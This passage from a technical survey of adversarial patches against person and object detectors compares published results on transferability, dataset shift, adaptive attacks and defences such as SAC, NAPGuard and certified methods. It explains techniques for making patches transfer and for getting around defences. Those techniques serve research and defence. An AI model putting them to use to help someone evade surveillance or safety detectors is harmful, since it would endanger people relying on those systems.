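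The output layers can still block transfer. A patch that lowers YOLOv2's objectness score may exploit quirks of the layers that compute that score, and another detector has different layers, trained with a different loss. Cheng and colleagues conclude that their patches transfer well within the YOLO family and within the R-CNN family. Their table also shows good transfer from Faster R-CNN to YOLO. Against YOLOv5, the Faster R-CNN patch did slightly better than the patch trained on YOLOv5 (39.37% against 40.32%, where lower is better). Transfer from YOLO to Faster R-CNN was much weaker.

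### Training for an unknown detector

The obvious remedy is to train the patch against several detectors at once, so that it doesn't depend on the quirks of any one of them. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* trains on two detectors and reports large effects on others. Adding up the losses is not enough, because the optimiser then mostly reduces the largest one. If one detector's loss is 5.0 and another's is 0.2, cutting the larger loss by a tenth lowers the sum by 0.5, while eliminating the smaller one lowers it by only 0.2. In *Ensemble-Based Blackbox Attacks on Dense Prediction*, Cai, Tan and Asif (2023) found that balancing the models' weights was critical to the success of ensemble attacks, although they did not use patches.

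In *T-SEA*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2022) aimed for similar results while training against a single detector. They compared the problem to overfitting, in which a network memorises its training data and does badly on new data. A patch can likewise overfit to the detector used to train it, so they adapted three remedies from ordinary network training.

- **More varied photos.** The training loop crops, flips and rotates the photos slightly and shifts their colours.
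- **A more varied detector.** Many backbones consist of residual blocks, each of which adds a correction $F(z)$ to its input $z$. A technique called ShakeDrop changes the output to $z+(\beta+\alpha-\beta\alpha)F(z)$, where $\beta$ is 0 or 1 with equal probability and $\alpha$ is a random number between 0 and 2. When $\beta$ is 1, the block works as usual. When $\beta$ is 0, the correction is multiplied by $\alpha$. If the input is 3 and the correction is 2, the usual output is 5, but with $\alpha=0.5$ it becomes 4. The patch therefore faces a slightly different network at every step.
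- **An incomplete patch.** In 90% of cases, the loop covers a random square of the patch with grey. The square's sides are 40% as long as the patch's, so the patch can't rely on any one area.

Cheng and colleagues also erase parts of the patch during training, but they let the photo show through the gaps because they suspect that a fixed fill colour would influence the learned pattern.

In its main comparison, *T-SEA* trained patches on YOLOv2 and tested them on seven other detectors. The method of Thys and colleagues gave an average mAP of 36.46%, and the T-SEA method gave 9.16%. But an "enhanced baseline" without any of the three remedies had already reached 16.59%. It differed from the older method only in its more patient learning-rate schedule and the size of the patch during training. Those two settings account for nearly three-quarters of the improvement.

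*T-SEA* also tests each remedy separately, with YOLOv5 as the training detector. Varied photos lowered the average on the other detectors from 48.25% to 42.42%, ShakeDrop lowered it to 39.40%, and the incomplete patch lowered it to 32.54%. All three together lowered it to 19.59%. The paper labels the starting point as the enhanced baseline, but its figures match those for the older method to the second decimal. If the label is wrong, the 19.59% also includes the benefit of the two settings. The paper also gives conflicting instructions for reimplementing the method, recommending a smaller patch during training in the text and a larger one in a figure caption.

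The choice of training detector mattered as much as the method, and success on that detector was a poor guide to transfer. The T-SEA patch trained on YOLOv2 averaged 9.16% on other detectors, while the one trained on the small YOLOv3-tiny averaged 47.93%, even though it cut YOLOv3-tiny itself to 0.51%.

*Higher-Order Adversarial Patches for Real-Time Object Detectors* uses a different source detector, one already hardened against patches. In one training scheme, patches from the second round of attack and defence did more damage across 21 ordinary YOLO detectors than first-round patches did. Patches from later rounds tended to do less damage.

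### The same patch, with and without a control

T-SEA also tested untrained squares. A grey square lowered Faster R-CNN's mAP to 61.75% and a square of random noise lowered it to 63.41%, although other papers using the same photos found that noise had almost no effect. All the trained patches in this table were optimized on YOLOv2.

| Test on the Inria photos | Noise, on YOLOv2 | Thys and colleagues' method, on YOLOv2 | Noise, on Faster R-CNN | Thys and colleagues' method, on Faster R-CNN |
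|---|---|---|---|---|
| *T-SEA* | 70.67% | 5.66% | 63.41% | 39.27% |
| Cheng and colleagues | 96.23% | 18.55% | not given | not given |
| *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* | 92.23% | 24.97% | 94.54% | 72.55% |

In the raw figures, the older method transfers well to Faster R-CNN in *T-SEA* (39.27%) and badly in *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (72.55%). The results are much closer when compared with noise patches, with differences of 24 and 22 points respectively. The T-SEA test evidently made every patch more harmful, perhaps because it used larger patches or counted objects that the detector barely found even without a patch.

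A control can also change how the target detectors rank. *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* reports that its superpixel patches transfer moderately well to the transformer DETR and least well to Faster R-CNN and the larger versions of YOLOv5. One patch left DETR at 48.89% and Faster R-CNN at 68.86%. But noise alone cut DETR to 77.68%, so the patch's advantage over noise was 29 points on DETR and 26 on Faster R-CNN. Most of the apparent difference between the detectors comes from DETR's greater sensitivity to any square.

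The same table shows that transfer to YOLOv5 depends on which version is tested. The patch made with Thys and colleagues' method left the smallest version, YOLOv5n, at 34.55% and the largest, YOLOv5x, at 80.65%. With noise, the figures were 91.89% and 88.40%. A paper that tests only the smallest version will therefore report much better transfer than one that tests only the largest.

T-SEA's own patches also transferred to Faster R-CNN in two later tests by other teams, beating the noise control each time, but by less than in the original test. Their advantage over noise was 47 points of mAP in the original test and 29 in *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection*, which used a wider range of photos. In the *AdvSerial* simulation, which rendered the patches on clothing, the released T-SEA patch hid the person from Faster R-CNN in 22.86% of cases, compared with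 6.29% for noise and 25.71% for the older patch by Thys and colleagues, so T-SEA no longer had its large lead over the older method.

### 280 patches against 28 detectors

Most transfer tables use only one patch per training detector, so a single unlucky training run can make a detector look like a poor source of transferable patches. Bayer and colleagues avoided this by training ten patches on each of 28 real-time detectors and testing them across the whole set. The detectors were versions of YOLOv7 to YOLOv10, YOLO-NAS and the transformer RT-DETR. They trained the patches on the Inria photos, following Thys and colleagues' procedure. In the tests, they placed a large patch at the centre of each person, three-quarters as wide as the shorter side of the person's box.

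Within a family, patches from larger networks usually transferred better than patches from smaller ones. The larger YOLOv9 and YOLOv10 networks were the best sources and were also the most resistant to patches from other families. The ten patches from YOLOv8-s transferred poorly as a group, so one unlucky run can't explain that result. This pattern has exceptions, and observing it in these families doesn't show why size helps.

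Patches from YOLO-NAS and RT-DETR transferred worst. But they were also poor at attacking their own detectors, which were damaged more by patches from most other families. Training apparently failed to find a strong patch for either family, perhaps because the loss suited them badly. If so, the result is weak evidence about whether a good RT-DETR patch would transfer.

All 28 detectors also reacted to a plain square of medium grey. Bayer and colleagues suggest, but haven't tested, that detectors may have learned during training to treat this shade as empty space, because developers commonly use it to pad photos and to fill the gaps when they combine several photos into one. Medium grey is a popular control, and if it suppresses detections by itself, subtracting its effect makes an adversarial patch look weaker than it is. T-SEA also uses this shade to cover part of the patch during training.

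### AdvSerial and TriPatch

Two papers from 2026 give very different pictures of transfer between families. *AdvSerial* trained clothing patterns on several detectors and measured how often each pattern hid a simulated pedestrian from the others:

| From | To | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5 | YOLOv2 | 87.05% |
| YOLO detectors | Faster R-CNN | 3.81% to 29.90% |
| YOLO detectors | D-DETR, a transformer | 16.19% to 61.90% |
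| D-DETR | YOLO detectors | 74.10% to 74.67% |

Plain grey clothing succeeded against Faster R-CNN in 5.90% of cases, so the weakest YOLO pattern did no better than grey cloth. The paper attributes the uneven results to differences in the detectors' output layers and training objectives, but it did not vary these separately. The strong transfer it reports from a transformer contrasts with the weak transfer that Bayer and colleagues found from RT-DETR. The two studies used different transformers, losses and patches, so neither result settles how well patches from transformers transfer in general.

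*Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models*, from April 2026, claims strong transfer in both directions between YOLO and Faster R-CNN. Its attack, TriPatch, minimises the detector's confidence, the overlap between predicted and true boxes, and a term meant to disrupt non-maximum suppression. The results table covers eight detectors, but its headings and the accompanying text disagree about which axis shows the training detector. The choice changes the result on the Inria photos considerably:

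| Direction | mAP if the text is right | mAP if the headings are right |
|---|---|---|
| YOLO detectors to Faster R-CNN | 32.21% to 44.25% | 1.15% to 36.86% |
| Faster R-CNN to YOLO detectors | 1.15% to 36.86% | 32.21% to 44.25% |

The text is more likely to be right than the headings. The best patch against a detector should usually be the one trained on it, which holds for five of the eight detectors if the text is right but only one if the headings are. The text also agrees with Cheng and colleagues, who found that patches transferred more easily from Faster R-CNN to YOLO than the other way.

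TriPatch then leaves Faster R-CNN with an mAP of 32% to 44%. This still looks like a much stronger result than *AdvSerial*'s success rate of at most 30%, but several differences could explain the gap.

Misplaced boxes also lower mAP, so an mAP of 40% does not mean that 60% of people go undetected. TriPatch's loss is designed to move boxes, so it probably hides fewer people than its low mAP figures suggest.

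TriPatch's digital tests include no grey or random square as a control. In the T-SEA test, which also used the detector's output on clean images as ground truth, a grey square left Faster R-CNN at 61.75%. If a grey square did as much damage in TriPatch's test, the trained pattern added 18 to 30 points to that damage. The best YOLO pattern in *AdvSerial* beat grey clothing by 24 points. The comparison is rough because the units differ and the control comes from another test, but it removes most of the apparent conflict.

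*AdvSerial*'s pattern covers about 85% of the body, far more than a patch on the chest. The larger area should make the attack stronger, so it can't explain *AdvSerial*'s lower transfer rates. The scenes may explain some of the difference, because *AdvSerial* renders folded clothing from a raised roadside camera, while TriPatch pastes flat squares onto ordinary photos.

Both papers also contain figures that need checking. *AdvSerial* reports a success rate of 79.24% for its own pattern against Faster R-CNN in its main comparison, and states that every pattern in that table was trained on YOLOv2. In its transfer matrix, however, no YOLO pattern exceeds 29.90% on that detector. One explanation is that the 79.24% belongs to a pattern trained on Faster R-CNN. If so, the paper's large lead over seven rival patches on that detector was measured by comparing a white-box attack with seven transferred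 ones.

TriPatch beats T-SEA on all eight detectors in the TriPatch paper's comparison, where each attack is trained on the detector it is tested on. But most of the T-SEA results there are much weaker than those in the T-SEA paper for the same photos. On Faster R-CNN, for example, TriPatch scores 28.40% and the rerun of T-SEA 31.16%, while the original T-SEA result was 3.08% (lower scores mean stronger attacks). Against the original figures, TriPatch would lose on five of the six detectors that both papers tested. A rerun with different settings can fairly give different results, but the table's YOLOv2 figure for T-SEA and four of its figures for Thys and colleagues' method match the T-SEA paper to the second decimal, which suggests that the table mixes copied and new measurements.

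Newer detectors are harder to attack. *AdvSerial* tested seven released patches, all made for YOLOv2, on the small versions of YOLOv8, YOLOv10 and YOLOv12. Six left recall above 91% on all three detectors, and the seventh cut it to 82.86% on YOLOv8. The paper's own pattern cut recall to 63.81% on YOLOv8 and 67.05% on YOLOv10, but only to 92.38% on YOLOv12, whose backbone relies on attention.

### New photos and new objects

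A patch can also fail on the detector it was made for when the photos change. Cheng and colleagues isolated this effect by testing patches made for YOLOv2 on that same detector, first with the Inria photos and then with COCO photos of people.

| Patch | Inria | COCO |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 96.23% | 89.18% |
| Thys and colleagues | 18.55% | 38.15% |
| T-SEA | 20.21% | 47.31% |
| DePatch | 17.75% | 30.37% |
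| Wu and colleagues | 57.11% | 64.73% |

Compared with Inria, noise did more damage on COCO, where many photos show only part of a person, but the three patches trained on Inria did less. Their advantage over noise shrank by 20 to 34 points. Cheng and colleagues say Wu and colleagues' patch did poorly on Inria because it was trained on COCO photos, but it did even worse on COCO. A more likely cause is that Cheng and colleagues extracted the patch image from the published paper, as Niederhut did with his screenshots. Their table also gives T-SEA an overall score of 7.57% on COCO, which should be about 70.57%. The misprint makes the weakest attack in that column look like the strongest.

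In T-SEA's own tests, the attack weakened more on new images than on new detectors. With the patch trained on YOLOv5, that detector scored 1.37% on Inria, and the other seven averaged 19.59%. YOLOv5 scored 37.28% on COCO and 38.71% on security-camera footage. On the security footage, the patch worked better against the other detectors, which averaged 19.91%, than against YOLOv5.

The size of the people in the photos may be part of the problem. *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* tested T-SEA patches trained on YOLOv2 on seven driving datasets and found an average mAP of 52.15%. In wide driving photos, pedestrians fill little of the frame. The paper's own attack, P³A, imitates this by adding a blank border to half of the training photos, enlarging them to as much as 1,920 pixels a side. If a detector shrinks a 640-pixel photo to 416 pixels, a person 300 pixels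 tall becomes 195 pixels tall. With the largest border, the same person becomes 65 pixels tall, and the patch has to work at that size. P³A reached an average of 37.44% on the driving photos, but it also uses a different loss, so the improvement can't be attributed to the border alone.

*Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* (2026) separates the two kinds of transfer more clearly. One test changes only the background behind computer-generated people, and another changes only the detector. Both include reference patterns for comparison. With new backgrounds, the best pattern still lowered average precision by 0.51. Across different YOLO detectors, the average drop was 0.37.

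TriPatch's results do not provide such a test, because the paper does not state whether its COCO patches were trained on COCO or on Inria. It says the attack generally works better on Inria, but its table shows a lower mAP on COCO in 55 of 64 combinations.

Transfer between kinds of object has been studied far less, and nearly all these tests concern people. According to the P³A paper, attacking cars or stop signs only requires a different target label, but that means training a new patch, so it doesn't show that a patch made to hide a person would also hide a car. A patch that lowers objectness is probably more likely to hide both than one that lowers the score for "person".

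Patches made for image classifiers still have little effect on detectors. In *The Unseen Adversaries* (2026), such patches lowered the mAP of five detectors on COCO by only 3 to 4 points. Adding image noise lowered it much further, from 36.88% to 20.89% for Faster R-CNN, and the paper presents this as successful transfer of the combined attack. However, the noise may have caused most of this drop, and the paper's table has no row for noise alone.

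### Black-box tests in front of a camera

Physical evidence of transfer is even more limited. *T-SEA* includes one demonstration, in which a patch on an iPad hides a person from YOLOv5 and SSD. Biton and colleagues made patches for Faster R-CNN and tried them on SSD, RetinaNet and YOLOv11. Confidence fell by an average of 39.1% with pasted patches and 52.4% with patches adjusted in front of the camera and projected onto the object. The projector's light may explain some of that difference. Results for the stop sign varied between detectors.

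Unreported failures may also make physical transfer look easier than it is. *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* reports that its superpixel patches transferred to several detectors in digital tests, but it omits the camera results for those detectors because the results were too weak. If ten teams tried a physical black-box attack and only the three with good results published, the published average would be high even though the attack usually failed. Wang and colleagues reported results for every combination of patch and car they tested, and their success rate was far below the average in the original papers.

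## Defences and how well they hold up when retested

Defences have a transfer problem too, because they have to stop patches their designers never saw. Papers that propose defences usually report success, but when Zheng, Sun and colleagues ran eleven defences against the same attacks in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025), at least one well-known defence did much worse than its own paper suggested.

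### Finding the patch and blacking it out

*Segment and Complete* (Liu, Levine and colleagues, 2021) describes SAC, a three-step defence that cleans the photo before it reaches the detector and leaves the detector itself unchanged. They are a different team from the Liu and colleagues who made DPatch.

1. A small network called a segmenter estimates, for every pixel, the probability that it belongs to a patch. SAC marks the pixels above 0.5.
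2. The marks usually have gaps, so SAC assumes that the patch is a square of one of a few sizes. It compares the marks with every possible square and counts the pixels where the two disagree. If they disagree on no more than a set share of the square's area, SAC blacks out the whole square.
3. The detector runs on the blacked-out photo.

Suppose the patch is 100 pixels square, and the segmenter marks 8,500 of its 10,000 pixels plus 500 pixels elsewhere. The disagreement is 1,500 + 500 = 2,000 pixels, or 20% of the patch's area. If the limit is 20% or more, SAC is guaranteed to cover the entire patch. This guarantee does not hold if the segmenter misses most of the patch.

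Segment and Complete (SAC) first trained its segmenter on 55,000 photos with patches made to attack Faster R-CNN, then on patches optimised to fool the segmenter itself. In the main test on COCO, Faster R-CNN had an mAP of 49.0% without a patch and 14.4% with a 100-pixel patch. SAC raised the mAP under attack to 45.0%, recovering 88% of the loss, and had no effect on the score for clean photos.

SAC was also tested on 138 photos of printed patches from *APRICOT*, where the attacks' success rate fell from 7.97% (11 photos) to 2.17% (3 photos). Because these counts are so small, the result is thin evidence about printed patches.

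### Teaching a network to recognise patches

Ad-YOLO, which Ji and colleagues proposed in 2021, adds a "patch" class to YOLOv2, so a detector that had 80 classes now gives each box 81 class scores. For a pedestrian with a patch on her chest, the correct output is a "person" box around her and a "patch" box around the patch. The extra class adds very little computing time. Training alternates between optimising patches against the detector and updating the detector.

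NAPGuard (2024) uses a separate detector that looks only for patches and is designed for natural-looking ones, such as a picture of a dog made with an image generator. It is based on the idea that a patch's adversarial effect lies mostly in its high frequencies, meaning fine detail and sharp changes between neighbouring pixels. In natural-looking patches, this detail resembles the surroundings and is hard to spot. Training therefore focuses on the features that make a patch harmful, and at test time NAPGuard suppresses those that make it look natural. For a pedestrian carrying the dog picture, it should output a box around the picture, which software can black out before the main detector runs. Zheng and colleagues point out that NAPGuard can draw only rectangles, was trained only on rectangular patches, and did worse on irregular shapes.

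### Training the detector on attacks

Adversarial training changes the weights of the detector itself. In the notation used for EOT, it looks for

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\delta}\; J\big(h_\theta(A(\delta,x,t)),\,y\big)\Big]$$

The inner step finds a patch $\delta$ that worsens the current detector's performance as much as possible. The outer step adjusts the detector's weights $\theta$ to reduce that effect, and the two steps repeat throughout training.

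Liu, Levine and colleagues adversarially trained a Faster R-CNN to compare with SAC. Each attack during training took 30 steps of 0.067, enough to move a pixel across its full range twice. One pass through COCO took about 32 hours on ten GPUs, so the ten passes would have taken nearly two weeks. The training raised the detector's score with a 100-pixel patch from 14.4% to 18.6%, but lowered its score on clean photos from 49.0% to 40.2%. Longer training might have helped, and adversarial training did far better against small patches on traffic signs in *REAP*.

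Attackers can also respond to a hardened detector by training a new patch against it. *Higher-Order Adversarial Patches for Real-Time Object Detectors* repeated this cycle several times with YOLOv10. Detectors from later rounds were more robust than those from earlier rounds. But a hardened detector resisted the patches it had trained on better than patches in general, and against patches from a still later round it recovered only part of the gap to its score with a plain grey patch.

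### Attacks that include the defence

An adaptive attack is one that the attacker optimises with the defence in the loop. If $D$ is the defence, such as a step that compresses or masks the photo, the attacker looks for

$$\hat{\delta}=\arg\max_{\delta}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D},\;t\sim\mathcal{T}}\big[\,J(h_\theta(D(A(\delta,x,t))),\,y)\,\big]$$

The only change from the ordinary attack is the $D$. Many defences contain steps without a usable derivative, such as the rounding in JPEG compression or SAC's cut-off at 0.5. Attackers get around this by running the real defence in the forward pass and replacing each such step with a simple approximation when they compute the gradient. For JPEG compression, Liu, Levine and colleagues assumed that the output equals the input, which is nearly true.

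The table gives mAP on COCO for several defences against 100-pixel patches. In the "Fixed attack" column, the patch was optimised without the defence in place.

| Defence | No patch | Fixed attack | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.0% | 14.4% | 14.4% |
| JPEG compression | 45.6% | 37.2% | 18.0% |
| Smoothing the whole photo | 46.0% | 38.1% | 17.5% |
| Local gradients smoothing (LGS) | 42.7% | 35.2% | 15.9% |
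| Adversarial training | 40.2% | 18.6% | 18.6% |
| SAC | 49.0% | 45.0% | 44.0% |

LGS smooths only the areas where neighbouring pixels differ sharply. Adversarial training has the same score in both columns because the attack already targets the retrained detector.

JPEG compression regained about two-thirds of the mAP lost to the fixed attack, but only a tenth of that lost to the adaptive attack. The fixed patch was easy to disrupt because it wasn't trained to survive compression. When compression was included in training, the optimiser found patterns that survived it. Niederhut's resizing and compression tests are limited as evidence about defences for the same reason, since he didn't train his patterns to survive either.

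A failed adaptive attack is harder to interpret than a successful one, because the attack may have been weak. SAC scored 44.0% against the strongest adaptive attack that its own designers found. Most of that result comes from training the segmenter on patches made to fool it, as the score was 18.7% without either this training or the step that completes the square.

### What certified defences guarantee

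A certified defence comes with a proof that no patch of a given size, even one from an adaptive attack, can hide certain objects. The proof covers only some of the objects in a dataset, and their share is called the certified recall.

*DetectorGuard* (Xiang and Mittal, 2021) runs an ordinary detector alongside a second network that only estimates where objects are. It raises an alert if the second network finds strong evidence of an object where the detector has drawn no box.

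The second network is hard to fool because each of its features depends on only a 33-by-33-pixel square. A patch 32 pixels wide can therefore affect at most 8 feature positions in each direction, or 64 of the 2,304 positions in a 416-pixel image. The network also replaces negative evidence with zero, so a patch can at most erase the evidence at those positions. To certify an object, Xiang and Mittal went through every possible patch location, erased the evidence a patch there could affect, and checked that a large enough cluster remained each time.

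*ObjectSeeker* (Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues, 2022) removed the need for alerts. It divides the photo with 30 vertical and 30 horizontal lines, evenly spaced. For each line, it runs the detector twice, blacking out a different side each time. That makes 120 masked photos, plus the original. Wherever a reasonably small patch is, some masks cover it completely, and the detector may then recognise the object from the part that remains.

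This produces many duplicate boxes. ObjectSeeker deletes a box from a masked photo if a box from the original photo covers more than 60% of it, and merges the boxes that are left. An attacker could try to exploit this step by creating a false box that causes the good one to be deleted. The certificate rules this out if

$$\frac{0.6\,|b_m|-|b_m\setminus b_{gt}|}{|b_{gt}|}>T$$

where $|b_m|$ is the area of the box from the masked photo, $|b_m\setminus b_{gt}|$ is the part of it outside the object's true box, and $|b_{gt}|$ is the area of the true box. Suppose the pedestrian's true box has 20,000 pixels, and the detector finds her upper half in a box of 10,000 pixels that lies entirely inside it. Any box that causes this one to be deleted must cover more than 6,000 of those pixels, so the surviving box still covers at least 30% of her. In their main tests, Xiang and colleagues set $T$ to zero,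 so any overlap at all was enough.

The table compares the two guarantees on Pascal VOC, using the figures from each paper. Both teams set the detector to find 80% of objects in clean photos.

| | DetectorGuard with YOLOv4 | ObjectSeeker with YOLOR |
|---|---|---|
| Guaranteed outcome | A box on part of the object, or an alert | A box of the right class that overlaps the object |
| Patch covered by the proof | One, 32 × 32 pixels in a 416 × 416 image (0.6%) | One square covering 1% of the image |
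| Certified recall, patch far from object | 24.6% | 58.9% |
| Certified recall, patch close to object | 18.6% | 46.7% |
| Certified recall, patch on object | 7.5% | 18.0% |
| Clean AP without and with the defence | 92.9%, 92.4% | 94.3%, 92.9% |
| Clean photos that cause a false alert | 4.0% | None |

On COCO, with 60% of objects found in clean photos, certified recall for a patch on the object was 1.9% for DetectorGuard and 15.5% for ObjectSeeker. Clean AP fell by 0.2 points with DetectorGuard and 1.0 point with ObjectSeeker. Some objects cannot be certified because the patch can cover them completely. Xiang and Mittal report that over 15% of the objects in Pascal VOC and 44% of those in COCO are smaller than their patch.

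A patch on clothing counts as a patch on the object, and ObjectSeeker certifies fewer than one in five objects against those. The guarantee covers square patches of up to 1% of the image, or about 41 pixels wide in a 416-pixel image. If a patch is half as wide as its wearer, as in some of the tests on people, the guarantee stops applying once the person is more than about 83 pixels wide. Certified recall drops as patches on the object get larger, but changes little with the size of patches off the object.

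DetectorGuard and ObjectSeeker also guarantee only weak outcomes. An attacker can still force DetectorGuard to raise an alert in every frame, and a box that overlaps only a pedestrian's elbow satisfies ObjectSeeker's guarantee. Neither defence is proven to stop an attacker from adding false boxes.

ObjectSeeker needs 121 detector runs per photo, although Xiang and colleagues report reaching 25 frames per second with eight GPUs and other optimisations. To handle two patches, they combined the masks into more than 7,000 pairs, covering every possible pairing. On 200 photos with two patches of 0.5% each, certified recall was 5.1% for patches on the object.

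Xiang and colleagues also reran DetectorGuard with YOLOR and a 1% patch. DetectorGuard certified 32.7% of objects against distant patches, compared with 61.9% for a version of ObjectSeeker that also ignores class labels. The rerun result was higher than the 24.6% originally reported, although the patch was usually larger. The two papers used different detectors, test photos and definitions of "far", so their certified recalls are only roughly comparable. The rerun was not independent, because Xiang and Mittal worked on both defences.

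### Eleven defences under common conditions

Zheng and colleagues tested 11 defences against 13 attacks on 11 detectors. They trained 94 types of patch and pasted each onto 1,000 photos from the Inria and COCO test sets, which made 94,000 images. Most of the attacks hide people from the detector, and some make it detect a person who isn't there.

The 13 attacks include three versions of T-SEA and two of another method, so there are ten distinct methods. The team retrained eight of the 13 on all 11 detectors, producing 88 patches, and the other five on one or two detectors each, producing six more. Many of these detectors were not the original targets, so a weak result from a patch retrained on one of them is not evidence against the original attack. For example, the team rebuilt the camouflage by Huang, Gao and colleagues on YOLOv3, although part of that attack targets Faster R-CNN's proposal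 network, which YOLOv3 lacks.

The team also rebuilt DIFFender partly from its paper because its published code was incomplete. They replaced the smoothing step in LGS with the masking that the other defences use, and turned Ad-YOLO's "patch" boxes into masks.

The next table gives average precision for people. The lowest score is the worst result for any combination of attack and detector.

| Defence | How it finds patches | Mean with patches | Lowest with patches | Without patches |
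|---|---|---|---|---|
| NutNet | Areas that a network trained on clean images reconstructs badly | 76.53% | 55.79% | 89.41% |
| PAD | Segments that differ from their surroundings | 76.12% | 40.99% | 91.41% |
| NAPGuard | A detector for patches | 75.94% | 46.93% | 92.68% |
| LGS (with masking) | Sharp changes between pixels | 71.58% | 29.55% | 86.64% |
| Ad-YOLO | An extra "patch" class | 63.12% | 26.59% | 92.69% |
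| SAC | A segmenter | 60.88% | 20.62% | 92.70% |
| Jedi | Areas of high entropy, or disorder | 58.85% | 18.96% | 87.86% |
| Zmask | Unusually strong activity inside the detector | 56.71% | 6.43% | 90.99% |
| DIFFender | An image generator guided by text | 56.23% | 11.98% | 86.55% |

Without a defence, the mean on clean photos is 92.70%. The top three defences are within 0.6 points of one another, so their order means little. PAD takes about 30 seconds per image, which is too slow for live video. NutNet has the best worst-case result, but it lowered the score of one detector, YOLOv7, whose average on photos with patches fell from 65.14% undefended to 63.66% with NutNet.

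The retest fully confirmed that SAC does no harm on clean photos, but not that it restores most of the lost performance. Against T-SEA patches, SAC raised average precision from 36.57% to 48.79%, recovering 22% of the loss, compared with 88% in its own paper. It also trailed LGS by 11 points, after leading by 10 in its own paper. The masking step probably helped LGS. In addition, SAC's segmenter was trained on patches made without a smoothness term, which attacks on person detection usually include.

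The paper's main table gives an average undefended score of 30.74%, which is probably too low as a baseline. A separate table gives undefended scores for five of the attacks, and they average 51.9%. Even if the three other attacks that the team ran on every detector had reduced the score to zero, the mean of all eight would still be 32.4%. If both tables cover the same detectors, the main table overstates the benefit of every defence. On those five attacks, SAC raised the score by an average of 9 points, and NutNet and PAD each raised it by about 25.

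Zheng and colleagues tested the two certified defences separately, using T-SEA patches and limiting their number and size. With one patch on YOLOv3, ObjectSeeker scored 69.16% and DetectorGuard 68.50%, compared with 87.42% for NutNet and 32.20% with no defence. This comparison undervalues the certified defences' guarantees, because NutNet's score does not measure how well it resists patches designed to defeat it. It is also a poor test of DetectorGuard, which never adds or repairs a box, so its gain over the undefended detector must depend on how the team scored its alerts.

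In tests of patches meant to make a detector see people who aren't there, undefended YOLOv2 had an average precision of 35.43%, where a higher figure means a stronger attack. PAD and NutNet cut this to zero, while Ad-YOLO left it at 35.13% because Ad-YOLO tends to classify the patch as a person. However, the photos contained no real people, so a defence could black out large parts of them without missing a real person.

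Zheng and colleagues photographed 30 printed patches with an iPhone at 3, 6 and 9 metres, producing 540 frames. Several defences overtook PAD in this test because it often mistook people for patches and blacked them out. All defences did worst when the patch was within about 30 degrees of facing the camera.

### Why finding the patch is not enough

Some papers judge a defence by how accurately it locates patches. Zheng and colleagues measured this with the IoU between the blacked-out area and the real patch. NAPGuard located patches best by a wide margin, but attacks succeeded least often against NutNet, which was only average at locating patches.

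Masks with the same IoU can differ greatly in how much of the patch they remove. Suppose a patch has 1,600 pixels. A mask that covers all of it and 4,800 pixels of background has an IoU of 1,600 / 6,400 = 25%. A mask that covers 400 pixels of the patch and nothing else also has an IoU of 25%, but it leaves three-quarters of the patch in place. On T-SEA patches, SAC, Ad-YOLO and PAD all had an IoU between 21% and 24%, but the detectors' average precision was 48.79%, 56.30% and 73.55% respectively.

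The paper therefore recommends the average precision of the attacked object as the main measure. This is sensible because the defence is meant to help detect that object. Average precision also falls when a defence blacks out the person along with the patch.

### Natural-looking patches and the gain from retraining

Natural-looking patches were the hardest to remove. The benchmark includes two attacks that make such patches with image generators, GNAP and DM-NAP. SAC changed the detectors' average precision by less than 0.2 points on either. NAPGuard, which was built for natural-looking patches, raised it by 7.78 points on GNAP and 2.78 on DM-NAP, compared with 42.64 on T-SEA.

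The gains are small partly because the attacks are weak. Undefended detectors still scored 73.48% with GNAP patches and 71.23% with DM-NAP, so the patches had lowered the score by only about 20 points. PAD recovered roughly half of that loss for GNAP and 62% for DM-NAP, which is close to the 66% it recovered for T-SEA. An attacker who chooses a natural-looking patch accepts a much weaker attack in exchange for a better chance of getting past the defence.

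Zheng and colleagues compared the frequencies in both kinds of patch and found little difference, although earlier work had blamed fine detail for the difficulty and NAPGuard is based on that idea. They argue that the defences fail because natural-looking patches come from a different distribution from the patches the defences learned to recognise. To measure this, they used the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the features a neural network extracts from two sets of images. A lower figure means the sets are more alike. For patches trained on Faster R-CNN, T-SEA's distance was 56.59 from the patches by Thys and colleagues, 149.47 from GNAP and 154.90 from DM-NAP.

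The TC-EGA attack is an exception that supports their argument. Its patches don't look natural, but those for YOLOv2 were far from the others by this measure, and they evaded NAPGuard better than GNAP and DM-NAP did on average. With NAPGuard, YOLOv2 scored 47.48% against these patches and 72.87% against T-SEA. The evidence is still a correlation across a handful of attacks.

If defences fail because the patches are unfamiliar, retraining them on more varied patches should help. Zheng and colleagues retrained SAC, Ad-YOLO and NAPGuard on 60% of their images. NAPGuard's score on DM-NAP rose from 71.37% to 85.71%, and the paper reports an average gain of 15.09 points.

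That average covers 21 comparisons (three defences against seven attacks) and is pulled up sharply by one, in which SAC's score on Wu and colleagues' patches rose from 4.17% to 71.29%. Without that case the mean gain is 12.5 points, and the median of all 21 is 8.0. Gains were larger on the two attacks held out of the training data, where scores had started lower, but Ad-YOLO still reached only 22.36% on Wu and colleagues' patches. The source of the data also mattered, as retraining on the smaller *APRICOT* dataset made NAPGuard worse on both unseen attacks. *The Unseen Adversaries* likewise names the shortage of patch datasets as a major obstacle to better defences.

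### When attackers adapt to the defence

Zheng and colleagues repeated the adaptive attacks from the original papers for five defences, including SAC, and designed new ones for the others. They report that adaptive attacks can substantially bypass existing defences. SAC was easy to bypass, and so was LGS once the attacker rewarded smoothness. PAD was barely affected. DIFFender held up better than NutNet, which did best against fixed patches. Jedi and Zmask also did relatively well.

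SAC's result contradicts its own paper, in which an adaptive attack lowered its mAP by only one point. Several differences in the benchmark could explain this. It uses one patch for many photos, makes the patches smooth, and places them on people, where even a perfect mask hides part of the person. SAC had also failed on some fixed patches, such as those by Wu and colleagues, so its weakness is not limited to adaptive attacks.

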